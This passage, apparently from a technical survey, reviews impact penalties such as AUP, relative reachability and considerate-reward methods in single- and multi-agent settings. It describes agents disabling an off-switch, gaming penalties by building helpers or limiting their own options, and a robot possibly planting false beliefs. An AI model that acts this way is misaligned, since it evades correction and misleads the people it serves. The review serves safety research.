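If the colleague always plugs the lamp back in at the next step, the penalty is 1. With $p = 0.5$ it is about 1.8, with $p = 0.1$ about 5.3, and if the colleague never comes it is 10. The agent does the same thing in all four cases. If the colleague gradually learns to ignore the lamp, the penalty rises tenfold, but an agent with old estimates still expects a penalty of 1. A reliable colleague also keeps the penalty low when the agent leaves work for others.

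Turner et al. proved that an agent's learned AUP values converge, but the proof assumes a single MDP with a fixed transition function. While another agent is learning, the transition function changes, so the proof does not apply. If that other agent is also adapting to the first, the values may never converge.

The agent may also be unable to see what the colleague is doing. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts AUP to partially observed environments by basing it on the agent's beliefs. This version of AUP is one of five components meant to make an agent accept correction and shutdown. Beliefs help when the agent is unsure whether the lamp is on, but they help with the colleague's changing habits only if they include how the colleague learns.

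AUP can also penalize an agent for a reaction it provokes. Suppose an inspection robot reports a cracked pipe, and a supervisor responds by permanently stopping the production line. An auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the line runs. The robot could attain 10 without the report but only 1 with it, because the line runs for just one more step, so the penalty is 9. If the line was already broken and the report gets it repaired one step later, the attainable value rises from 0 to 9. The penalty is again 9, because AUP takes the absolute value of the change. AUP therefore penalizes the robot most for telling people things they are likely to act on.

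The designer could remove this penalty by holding the supervisor's behaviour fixed at what it would have been without the report. But the same change would remove the penalty for a false fire alarm that sends a crowd towards a narrow exit. Both effects work through other people's decisions, so the designer needs another way to distinguish them.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the penalty needs some notion of whether an effect is good or bad. In their example, a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste may produce a small amount of toxic waste rather than a larger amount of harmless waste. Auxiliary rewards could express such preferences, but the designer would have to specify them well enough across all states, which is close to the problem that impact penalties were supposed to avoid.

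Lindner and colleagues also discuss environments where small actions change nearly everything that follows. Every ordinary action then has a large penalty, so the agent does nothing unless the penalty weight is set too low to prevent real harm. A street full of people who react to one another is probably somewhat sensitive in this way. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than two particular futures, an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, but they knew of no penalty that did so.

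### Two conveyor belts and three baselines

An agent interferes when it blocks changes made by others because they count as impact relative to its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid representing a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats the dish if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish on the way.

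Agents with relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt when the baseline was the starting state. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no state containing it is reachable, and the penalty counts this as a loss. Agents with either inaction baseline left the dish alone nearly every time. Turner and colleagues found the same problem in a grid where a pallet is moving towards a human. AUP blocked the pallet with the starting-state baseline but not with the inaction baselines.

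The simpler return-to-baseline measure did not cause interference even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices.

The belt with the vase tests for offsetting, which means undoing a useful effect. The table compares how relative reachability, with a discount slightly below 1, behaves on the two grids.

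| Baseline | Belt with sushi | Belt with vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the dish from the customer | Agent keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction from the beginning | Agent leaves the dish alone | Agent puts the vase back and it breaks |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the dish alone | Agent keeps the vase safe |

With undiscounted relative reachability, the agent avoided offsetting even under the inaction baseline. It can always put the vase back on the belt, so taking the vase off makes no state unreachable, and there is no penalty to reduce by offsetting.

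Offsetting gets worse if other agents have adapted to what the agent did. Suppose a robot clears a blocked passage to make a delivery, and people start to walk through it. In the baseline where the robot does nothing from the beginning, the passage stays blocked and everyone keeps taking the long way round. If the penalty covers every difference from that baseline, the robot continues to be penalized for the change in traffic, and it can reduce the penalty by blocking the passage again.

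The stepwise baseline avoids this because people's new routes become part of the comparison as soon as they use them. Turner and colleagues write that this baseline is meant to allow for the responses of other agents, including humans, and that it treats the world as continually rearranging itself around the agent's actions.

### Filtering out what others would have done

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a formal definition of interference. They remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra reward for avoiding side effects. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the expected discounted sum of this extra reward under policy π, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The agent has an interference incentive if, for some policy π,

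$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In other words, with no task to do, the agent could still gain by departing from the default.

Their own method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state. This reward alone gives the agent a reason to take food away from a human, since nobody can use eaten food in a later task. They therefore add a simulated reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the beginning. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if the reference agent could complete it too, and the credit depends on the slower of the two. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove that the agent has no incentive to interfere. The proof covers other agents only if their reactions are completely predictable.

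The same filter also removes the incentive to protect anything that another agent is going to destroy. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, by Schimpf and Fluri, describes a case in which the first AI of its kind has a future-task reward and someone will later build a second, hostile one. In the simulation, the reference agent does nothing to stop this, so the hostile AI wrecks the planet and the reference agent can't complete any reasonable future task. The real agent's future-task reward is then zero whatever it does, even if it has prevented the disaster in the real world, and only its unsafe task reward is left. Schimpf and Fluri present this as an untested hypothesis, but it seems to follow from the algorithm.

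Under relative reachability with the inaction baseline, an agent might break a vase at step 3 that another agent would have broken at step 5. The first agent is then penalized for at most two steps, because the vase would have been broken by step 5 anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline to describe what happens by default, not what ought to happen. A bad default outcome is not a side effect of the agent's actions, because the agent did not cause it. Schimpf and Fluri argue that a safe AI may have to take drastic action against a dangerous one, and they criticize relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method for not distinguishing good interventions from bad ones. A filter based only on what would have happened without the agent treats a hungry customer and a vandal alike. The disagreement is about what the penalty is for, and a different baseline would not settle it.

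### Effects that arrive later through someone else

Because the stepwise baseline accepts whatever has already happened, it is weak at catching delayed effects, including those that depend on another agent's decision.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an off-switch. An agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is 1, so the penalty is tiny. With the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments, comparing with being shut down would instead give a penalty of 250. In their gridworld, the version of AUP without a model of the environment disabled the switch for this reason.

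Simulating inaction over several steps fixes this case, because the agent shuts down in one simulated future and stays on in the other. The planning agents in those experiments looked up to nine steps ahead, but other agents often take longer than that to respond. For example, if a delivery robot stops for every pedestrian, people may learn over several months to step out without looking. A nine-step simulation of a single stop would not show this change, and once people have the habit, it is part of the baseline.

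A longer simulation has a different problem, because the agent does nothing in it after the first step. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may jump but cannot plan its landing. The other agents in the simulation also respond to this inaction. For example, a driver might swerve because the robot ahead suddenly stopped, although the real robot would have kept moving. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead, which would make the other agents' reactions more realistic, provided the agent can predict them.

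Even with a good simulation of inaction, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm that its own earlier action set in motion. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

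The calculation is the same if a thief comes in instead of the wind. AUP can also penalize the agent a second time for closing the door, because saving the vase raises the attainable value of a goal that involves it. AUP uses the absolute value of the change, so it penalizes this gain too.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend using inaction from the beginning as the baseline after all. There the door is closed and the vase is whole, so the agent gains by closing the door. To keep the agent from also undoing its task, they propose rewarding every state in which the task is complete.

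Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward for those states that is large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore their side effects. Many tasks have no distinct completed state. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid shutdown.

They suggest using a causal graph of the task instead. The agent could then undo any effect except the consequences of reaching its goal. The vase's survival is a consequence of the goal of rescuing it from the belt, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the store. They can describe this distinction for tasks with a clear goal state but leave other tasks open, and they conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

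### When a helper does the work

Relative reachability can treat states as reachable when reaching them depends on help that never comes. Stuart Armstrong shows in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that AUP can fail to measure the power of a helper even when it does help. In his example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a blue button in a grid. The only auxiliary reward is 1, given the first time any robot steps on a red button. AUP therefore measures how soon the agent could get the red button pressed.

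If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts ten steps from the red button, its attainable value is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The short route to the blue button passes within one step of the red one, where the attainable value would be 0.9. With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the increase of 0.55 at that point, so it may prefer a longer route.

Now suppose the agent stays where it is and a helper it built takes the short route. When the helper is one step from the red button, the agent is still ten steps away and can attain only 0.35, so the penalty is 0. The formula maximizes over the agent's own policies and treats the helper's program as a fixed part of the environment.

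The penalty does rise for some helpers. If the helper obeys orders, the agent could order it onto the red button, so the agent can attain more and the penalty goes up. The same happens if the helper is going to press the red button anyway, because the agent only has to wait. The penalty misses the power of a helper that the agent doesn't control and that doesn't act on the auxiliary goal. According to Armstrong, AUP was meant to stop the agent from becoming *able* to change certain things, but with such a helper it only stops the agent and the helper from changing them.

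A penalty on losses works better. If the agent has to give up its own legs to build a mobile helper, it can no longer reach the red button afterwards, and the penalty counts that loss. Armstrong concludes that, with the inaction baseline, helpers undermine the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, which is mainly meant to keep states reachable.

The gap is wider with the stepwise baseline. Once the helper is running, the agent can do nothing, which always has zero penalty. Only the earlier steps can incur a penalty, and Armstrong gives simple cases in which none of them changes what the agent can attain. In a shared environment, the agent might not need to build a helper, because another company's robot may already be there and ready to do the job.

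AUP depends on what the agent could do in the future, so even without a second machine, an agent can reduce its penalty by restricting its own options. In Armstrong's example, an agent that makes itself unable to turn can walk past the red button without becoming any more able to reach it.

An obvious repair is to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but Armstrong objects that the designer would have to identify helpers in advance and say what else each could have done. The helper could be as simple as a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and it is hard to say how a robot with a fixed program is different.

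A designer who already has a list of the agents can take the maximum over joint policies without having to identify helpers. In the example, the attainable value would rise to 0.9 as the helper approached the button. But the list would also include people, so giving someone a key or teaching them a skill would raise the group's attainable value and incur a penalty.

In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one commenter considers removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the penalty no longer cancels out when the helper is equally useful in both cases. The same commenter notes that the agent would then have a reason to stop humans from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The formula does not distinguish between humans and helpers. Another suggestion was to compare each state with the one just before it, but the objection was that this distorts the penalty for rewards that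 change with time and does not prevent the agent from building a helper.

The commenters also disagree about whether a short formula can ever be enough. One argues that a robust penalty would probably need detailed knowledge of its surroundings, because if a couple's son breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on the son's age and much else. Another replies that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is irrelevant. The SafeLife results support the claim that simple measures work, but they come from an agent surrounded by cell patterns rather than by other agents that could do its work.

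## Penalties that protect what other agents can do

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself could still do. A penalty could instead measure what other agents can still do, so that a broken vase counts as harm only if someone loses something by it. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach and defines a negative side effect as one that impedes the future wellbeing or agency of others. Since the same change can help one agent and hurt another, the designer has to decide whose future counts and how much.

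### A reward that counts other agents' futures

In their setup, one learning agent acts first and the others use the environment after it has finished, like students who share a kitchen and cook one after another. The learning agent's reward is

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

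where $r_1$ is its task reward, a terminal state is one in which it has finished, and $F$ scores how well others can do from the state it leaves behind. The two weights, which the researchers call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and the others' future count.

To calculate $F$, the designer supplies a set of possible value functions, each with a probability $P(V)$. A value function $V(s)$ gives the total reward that someone can expect from state $s$ onwards. It may represent one person, one of several guesses about the same person, or a whole group. The learning agent therefore doesn't need to know how many others there are or what actions they can take, but somebody must know how good each final state would be for them.

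The researchers give three versions of $F$:

- The expected value for others, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$.
- The lowest value among all $V$ with a probability above zero.
- The expected value without credit for improvements, $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the agent started.

In one experiment, six agents enter a grid by different doors and all want to play with the same doll. With no extra reward, the learning agent takes the doll away. Under the first version, it leaves the doll near most of the doors. Under the second, it puts the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. Under the third, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six.

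The kitchen experiments compare the first version with a simplified form of Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method, which counts only tasks the learning agent itself might do later. In each table cell, the first number is the extra steps the learning agent takes, and the second is the extra steps the next agent needs.

| Scenario | No extra reward | Own future tasks count | Next agent's tasks count |
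|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, next agent cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, next agent cannot finish | 1, next agent cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, next agent cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The two methods lead to different behavior only when the two agents differ from each other. In the peanut scenario, the next agent has an allergy, so the kitchen needs disinfecting, which takes two steps, rather than just cleaning, which takes one. In the salt scenario, the learning agent is tall and puts the salt on the top shelf. It could easily reach the salt again, but the next agent needs an extra step. In the cookie scenario, the learning agent turns the oven on for the next agent under both methods, which saves that agent two steps.

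In all four scenarios, the learning agent knew the next agent's value function exactly. The results therefore show how the reward affects the agent's behaviour when its information is correct, but not how an agent could get that information. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong distribution over value functions could make the agent's behaviour harmful.

They deliberately used a single learning agent and treated the others, which follow fixed policies, as part of the environment. They argue that in many real settings an agent can't compel people to cooperate, so it should be able to be considerate by itself.

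### How much weight others should get

In a grid inspired by Minecraft, two agents need the same key to make a box. If the first agent places zero weight on the second, it leaves with the key and the second can't make anything. With a small positive weight, the first agent returns the key on its way out and loses little or no reward. With a larger weight, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the second agent, but it loses more reward than the second gains, so their average reward falls.

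Giving one agent more weight can also hurt a third agent. In another grid, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 if anybody walks through it. Agent 1 gives agent 3 the same weight as itself. Agent 1 walks through the garden if it gives agent 2 a weight of 0, and goes around if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, agent 1 gives up 50 to build a fence, and agent 3 then has to take the longer path too.

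Without a fence, agent 3 walks through the garden and agent 2 loses another 20. If we ignore the extra steps, the fence is worth building once the weight exceeds 50/20 = 2.5. With a weight of 1, agent 1 would also build it if agent 2's recorded loss were 200 instead of 20. The researchers describe this as a general problem, because different agents' rewards may be on very different scales and nobody has a reliable way to choose weights that correct for it. They also note that someone could deliberately set the weights to make an agent harm others.

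A variant of the reward needs less information because it replaces value functions with the set of states from which each of the other agents could start a given task. In one test, five agents may later need the key to a mail room, but not all of them can enter every room where the key can be stored. With a weight of 1, the learning agent leaves the key where 40% of them can reach it, with a weight of 5 where 80% can, and with a weight of 25 where all of them can. At a weight of 5, giving the last 20% access is worth only 0.2 × 5 = 1 extra step, so one agent cannot get the key at all, even though average access is high.

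The reward can also give the agent a reason never to finish, since the term for others is added only at the end and may be negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if finishing is possible, there is no discounting and every step has a negative reward, because never finishing would then give a total reward of negative infinity.

### Protecting goals or protecting plans

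In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith work out the same idea for classical planning, where the effects of every action are known and certain. In their example, a truck drives to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean only three cells, but it would have to clean four to keep all three goals achievable.

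A goal-set-preserving plan keeps as many of the listed goals as possible achievable by the agents they belong to. With three cells, the truck can preserve at most two goals. It can preserve both of the beaver's goals and none of the raccoon's, or one for each animal. The two plans are equally good under this definition because only the total number of goals preserved matters.

A plan-set-preserving plan instead keeps as many of the other agents' actual plans working as possible. This spares them from having to plan again, and it protects those who don't know that anything has changed. In the example, though, it rules out the fairer choice, in which the truck saves one goal for each animal. That choice keeps only one plan working, because the raccoon would have to reach the fountain by a different path from the one it had planned. The truck therefore has to save both of the beaver's plans,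 and the raccoon can't get to the fountain.

Both definitions have probabilistic versions, which maximize the chance that whoever acts next can still succeed. To find such plans with existing planning software, Klassen and McIlraith turn the others' goals into soft goals, which are optional but earn utility if the plan achieves them. The program makes a separate copy of the world for each future goal and checks whether the right agent could achieve it there.

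Because the copies are separate, the goals can't interfere with one another. Suppose two beavers both need the only log. Each could get it by acting alone, so the method counts both goals as protected, although at most one beaver will succeed. This matters little when only one other agent acts afterwards, which is the case Klassen and McIlraith consider. The limitations they list include environments where agents operate at the same time.

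### Keeping options open for several principals

An agent may also work for several principals, the people or organizations it is supposed to serve. Suppose there are two principals, one who wants tea and one who wants coffee, and they agree that the agent should maximize a weighted average of their rewards. The agent then usually specializes in one drink and gives up the ability to make the other. This may be acceptable if the principals bargain only once, but they may later gain resources or change their minds.

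MP-AUP, a 2021 extension of AUP to several principals, is meant to keep the agent able to serve each of them. In the drinks example, the agent stays where it is until it gets a new reward function. A small derivation shows when waiting of this kind pays. Suppose the agent can equip a kitchen permanently for tea or for coffee, and either is worth 10 to the principal who wants it. The weights are 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, but with probability $p$ the principals will swap them at the next step. Measured by the weights that hold in the end, equipping the kitchen for tea now is worth

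$$10\,[\,0.6(1-p) + 0.4p\,] = 6 - 2p$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step and then choosing is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so waiting is better if $p$ is above 0.3. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* argues more generally that an agent that learns its true objective only later does best by trading off its current, imperfect reward against its ability to complete a range of future tasks.

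MP-AUP remains a sketch, and its inventor had given little thought to cases with more than two principals. It also assumes that the principals can still correct the agent, because an agent that can serve them all may never do so. It doesn't cover cases with several agents, since an agent that can make tea may still prevent another from making it.

### When helping one person restricts another

The methods so far need some knowledge of what others want. Empowerment avoids this by measuring how much a person's actions influence which state they end up in. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between a person's sequence of actions and their state some steps later. Someone who can reliably bring about any of $k$ outcomes has an empowerment of $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1 bit for two outcomes and 3 bits for eight. *AvE* (2020) proposed assistants that help by raising a person's empowerment,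 which doesn't require knowing the person's goal, and tested them with real users.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander to small grids where an assistant learns to increase one user's freedom of action. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and both can stand on the same goal square at once, so they are not competing. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal. The researchers tried four objectives for the assistant: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance of the positions where the user might end up, the number of states the user can reach, and the entropy of those states.

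All four objectives led the assistant to reduce the bystander's empowerment in all four example grids. In one grid, it pushed a box sideways and blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. It would have helped the user just as much by moving aside. In another, it could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so more often as training went on.

The researchers then moved the goals and keys in the hallway grid to create 110 variations. The assistant with the empowerment objective disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular placement of the goals. But it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere, because the researchers designed the layout around a narrow hallway and placed the user in a corner to make the contrast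 stronger.

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose certain actions help the user but harm the bystander by at least $\delta$ each, and the assistant takes them more often than a reference assistant would, by a total of $\eta$. If everything else it does differently benefits the bystander by at most $\epsilon$, the bystander's loss is at least $\eta\delta - \epsilon$. This bound follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it identifies the places to check, such as any passage the assistant can close.

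One remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This worked well for the bystander, better than the researchers expected. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 variations and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether an assistant should accept such a loss for its user. The sum would also be harder to calculate with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know which actions each of them can take.

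### Adding up power across people

A plain sum of logarithms can also reward an assistant for taking away one person's choice. Suppose two people have two options each, for a total of 2 bits. If the assistant leaves one person with a single option and gives the other eight, the total rises to 0 + 3 = 3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that would rule this out. They developed it further in 2026 and derived its form from a list of axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Let $C_h^g$ be the discounted probability that person $h$ reaches goal $g$ if they try. The person's power $I_h$ and the combined power $P$ of everyone are

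$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \left(C_h^g\right)^{\zeta}, \qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The exponent ζ is above 1, which favours reliable options. With the suggested value of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit and a choice between two coin tosses is worth 0 bits. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the measure protects people who have little power.

With ξ = 1, a person with $k$ options available with certainty contributes $1/k$ to the second sum, which the robot tries to keep small. In the example above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 before the change and 1 + 1/8 after it, so the robot does worse by making the change. No number of options for the second person would compensate for leaving the first person with only one.

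With three people, the protection fails at the same ξ. If each starts with two options, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to a single option and the other two get five each, the sum is 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that one person's last choice is safe from the combined gains of up to $2^{\xi} - 1$ others who had two options each. Protecting everyone's last choice in a town of 1,000 people therefore requires a ξ of about 10. At that value, a person with four options counts only 1/1,024 as much as a person with two, so the robot would give almost no weight to the losses of people with more options.

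The measure also favours redistribution. With ξ = 1, suppose one person has four options and another has two, giving a sum of 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Taking two options from the first and giving three to the second lowers the sum to 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7, so the robot would do it. An impact penalty based on each person's losses would count this change as harm. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot may move power between people, and they don't think this is clearly undesirable. They also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly.

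Neither paper tests the formula for aggregating across people. The 2025 experiment had one robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and does not cover how much power people have over one another.

### If every agent protects the others

Every experiment above has only one considerate agent. The results that follow are derivations from the definitions.

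The designer first has to decide what "the other agent's reward" means when that agent is considerate too. Suppose each agent's total reward $U$ is its own task reward $r$ plus α times the other's *total* reward. Then

$$U_1 = r_1 + \alpha U_2, \quad U_2 = r_2 + \alpha U_1, \quad \text{hence} \quad U_1 = \frac{r_1 + \alpha r_2}{1 - \alpha^2}$$

With α = 1, this has no general solution. With α = 10, a weight used in the garden and doll experiments, the denominator is −99, so each agent would score higher when both tasks went worse. The problem disappears if each agent counts only the other's task reward.

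In that case, agents with α = 1 all maximize the same total, and no agent can gain by departing from the joint policy that achieves the highest total. Larger weights can make agents help each other even when helping lowers the total. If carrying materials leaves the carrier 3 worse off and the other agent 1 better off, an agent with α = 4 will do it. When two such agents carry materials for each other, each loses 3 and gains 1, so both would be better off if neither gave any weight to the other's outcome.

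How the designer adds up the others' losses matters more as the group grows. Suppose ten robots share a building with one charged battery, which is worth 1 to whichever robot takes it. If the designer computes each robot's value function as though that robot will act next, then when one robot takes the battery, each of the other nine loses 1. A robot that adds up these losses with a weight of 1 compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 9 and leaves the battery alone. All ten do the same, so nobody uses it. The sum overstates the loss, because only one of the other nine could have had the battery. Averaging over who might act next gives a loss of 1 instead of 9, so a robot with a weight slightly below 1 would take it.

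A penalty that counts the others' losses still requires a choice between the idle and the actual comparison. Suppose a person can leave a building by any of three doors or stay inside, which gives them four options, or 2 bits. Three robots each want to park in front of a different door, which is worth 0.5 to each of them, and each robot's penalty is the number of bits that the person loses. Under the idle comparison, each robot expects to leave the person three options, a loss of $2 - \log_2 3$, or about 0.42 bits. This is less than parking is worth, so all three robots park and the person is trapped. Taking turns helps here, as it did in the corridor, because the second robot would take about 0.58 bits from the person and so stays away.

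## Sharing one penalty among cooperating agents

A joint penalty is a single side-effect penalty computed from what all agents do together. It removes the need to choose between the idle and the actual comparison, because it requires no assumption about what the other agents are doing. When three robots block the corridor, the joint penalty is 10. However, each robot controls only its own movements, so it is difficult to decide how each should respond to the penalty. The robots could choose their actions together, or a central program could divide the penalty among them so that each robot can plan alone with its own share. Researchers call this division credit assignment.

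In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) have the agents choose together, while Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide the penalty among the agents. The worked examples below are derived from the two papers' formulas and are not published results.

### Separate tasks and a joint penalty

Both papers use a decentralized Markov decision process (Dec-MDP), which is an MDP with several agents that each choose their own actions. They assume that the tasks are independent. What happens to one robot depends only on its own state and action, and the total task reward is the sum of the robots' rewards:

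$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i T_i(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad R_1(s,a) = \sum_i R_1^i(s_i, a_i)$$

Without the side-effect penalty $R_N(s,a)$, each robot could solve its own MDP and ignore the others. The penalty depends on the joint state and joint action, so the robots' decisions depend on one another.

Neither paper subtracts the penalty from the reward. Instead, they rank the two objectives. The task comes first, and an agent may reduce side effects only by choosing among actions that keep its task reward close to the best it could get. The slack δ is the amount of task reward the agent may give up. If $Q(s,a)$ is the task value of action $a$ in state $s$, the agent may choose from

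$$A_2(s) = \{\, a : Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \eta \,\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

An agent that gives up η at every step loses at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ in total.

With a ranking, the designer doesn't need a weight such as β or λ to convert between two quantities that may have nothing in common. But while AUP's penalized reward limited the total disturbance, with a limit that rose with the reward at stake, slack limits only the loss of task reward, not harm. If keeping the corridor open would reduce each robot's task reward by more than its slack allows, the robots block it, however large the penalty is.

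The slack rule can also forbid an action whose total loss is well within the slack. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a robot may give up 40 units of task reward. Then η is 0.05 × 40 = 2, so a detour that loses 3 units of reward once is forbidden. To allow it, the designer would have to raise the slack to 60.

### Choosing actions together

Choosing together becomes difficult as the group grows. In one test problem, each robot works in its own area of 25 squares and is either pushing a box or not, so it has 50 possible states. Two robots have 2,500 joint states, and six have $50^6$, or about 15.6 billion.

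Choudhury and colleagues therefore use an interaction graph, which records which agents can cause side effects together. Each link joins a group $l$ of agents, and the joint penalty is the sum of the groups' penalties:

$$R_N(s,a) = \sum_l R_l(s_l, a_l)$$

Their algorithm is called coordinated lexicographic Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, without a model of the environment, and "lexicographic" refers to the ranking of objectives. At each step of training:

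1. Each agent discards the actions that would cost its task more than the slack allows.
2. It sends the list of remaining actions to the other members of its groups.
3. The agents exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the lowest expected penalty, $\sum_l Q_l(s_l, a_l)$.
4. They carry out these actions, and each agent updates its own task values.
5. In each group, one agent acts as the delegate and updates the group's table of expected penalties.

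The delegate's update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the latest experience:

$$Q_l(s_l,a_l) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_l(s_l,a_l) + \alpha\,[\,r_l + \gamma\, Q_l(s'_l, a^*_l)\,]$$

Here $r_l$ is the penalty the group has just received, $a^*_l$ is the group's part of the best joint action in the next state, and α is the learning rate. After training, the agents observe one another's states and repeat only the first three steps.

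In the corridor, the three robots would form one group. Each can enter or wait, which gives eight combinations, and the table would list a high penalty for every combination with two or more robots inside. If waiting is within their slack, they choose a combination with at most one robot inside. Both single-agent comparisons missed this case, and the robots can handle it without dividing the penalty.

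However, the method takes the interaction graph as given, so a designer has to know which robots could cause harm together before knowing what the harm is. Choudhury and colleagues also assume that each such group is much smaller than the whole team. If any six robots in a fleet of 20 could cause a blockage, all 20 belong to one group and the graph does not simplify the problem. Their message-passing method, Max-Sum, is guaranteed to find the best combination only when the graph has no loops. All their test graphs were trees, which have no loops, but on a busy warehouse floor nearly every robot may meet every other, which would create many loops.

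### Learning the penalty from people

The agents don't know at the start what counts as a side effect. A simulator learns this from a person who approves or disapproves joint actions. Approved actions get a penalty of 0, and disapproved ones get a fixed positive penalty. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, then predicts the penalty for joint actions that nobody has judged.

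Choudhury and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the questions. Random queries sample from all joint states and actions. Trajectory queries show the person what the agents do when they mostly follow their original policies. Trajectory queries need fewer answers, since they cover only situations the agents reach. In one test problem, though, the results with trajectory queries fluctuated, and asking more questions did not reliably improve them. An agent that starts avoiding side effects leaves its old routes and gets into situations the person never saw. In that problem, random queries did nearly as well as a perfect model of the penalty.

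Both ways assume that the person answers without error. This assumption may be stronger for joint harm than for harm caused by one agent, because the person has to judge a combination of actions that each look harmless alone.

### What coordination achieved and what it cost

In the box-pushing problem, each robot pushes a box across its own area as fast as it can. One robot pushing a box over a noisy floor surface makes negligible noise, but robots in neighbouring areas that do so at the same time receive a penalty of 10. In the painting problem, robots paint walls in a building with narrow corridors. The penalty is 5 when more than one robot is in a corridor, or 10 if a person is nearby.

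The researchers compared the coordinated algorithm with two simpler ones. In the first, each group's penalty is split equally among its members, who then learn without communicating. In the second, each agent learns from its own penalty, which the researchers assumed was available. In practice nobody would have such a penalty, because the harm comes from the agents' combined actions.

With six robots in the box-pushing problem, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, and the equal split removed about 50%. With seven robots, coordination removed 90%. The table shows the average percentage of task value that each robot gave up.

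| Robots | Coordinated | Penalty split equally | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.06 | 6.63 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 7.25 | 7.45 | 5.23 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 9.47 | 3.65 |
| 7 | 35.91 | 45.65 | 26.36 |

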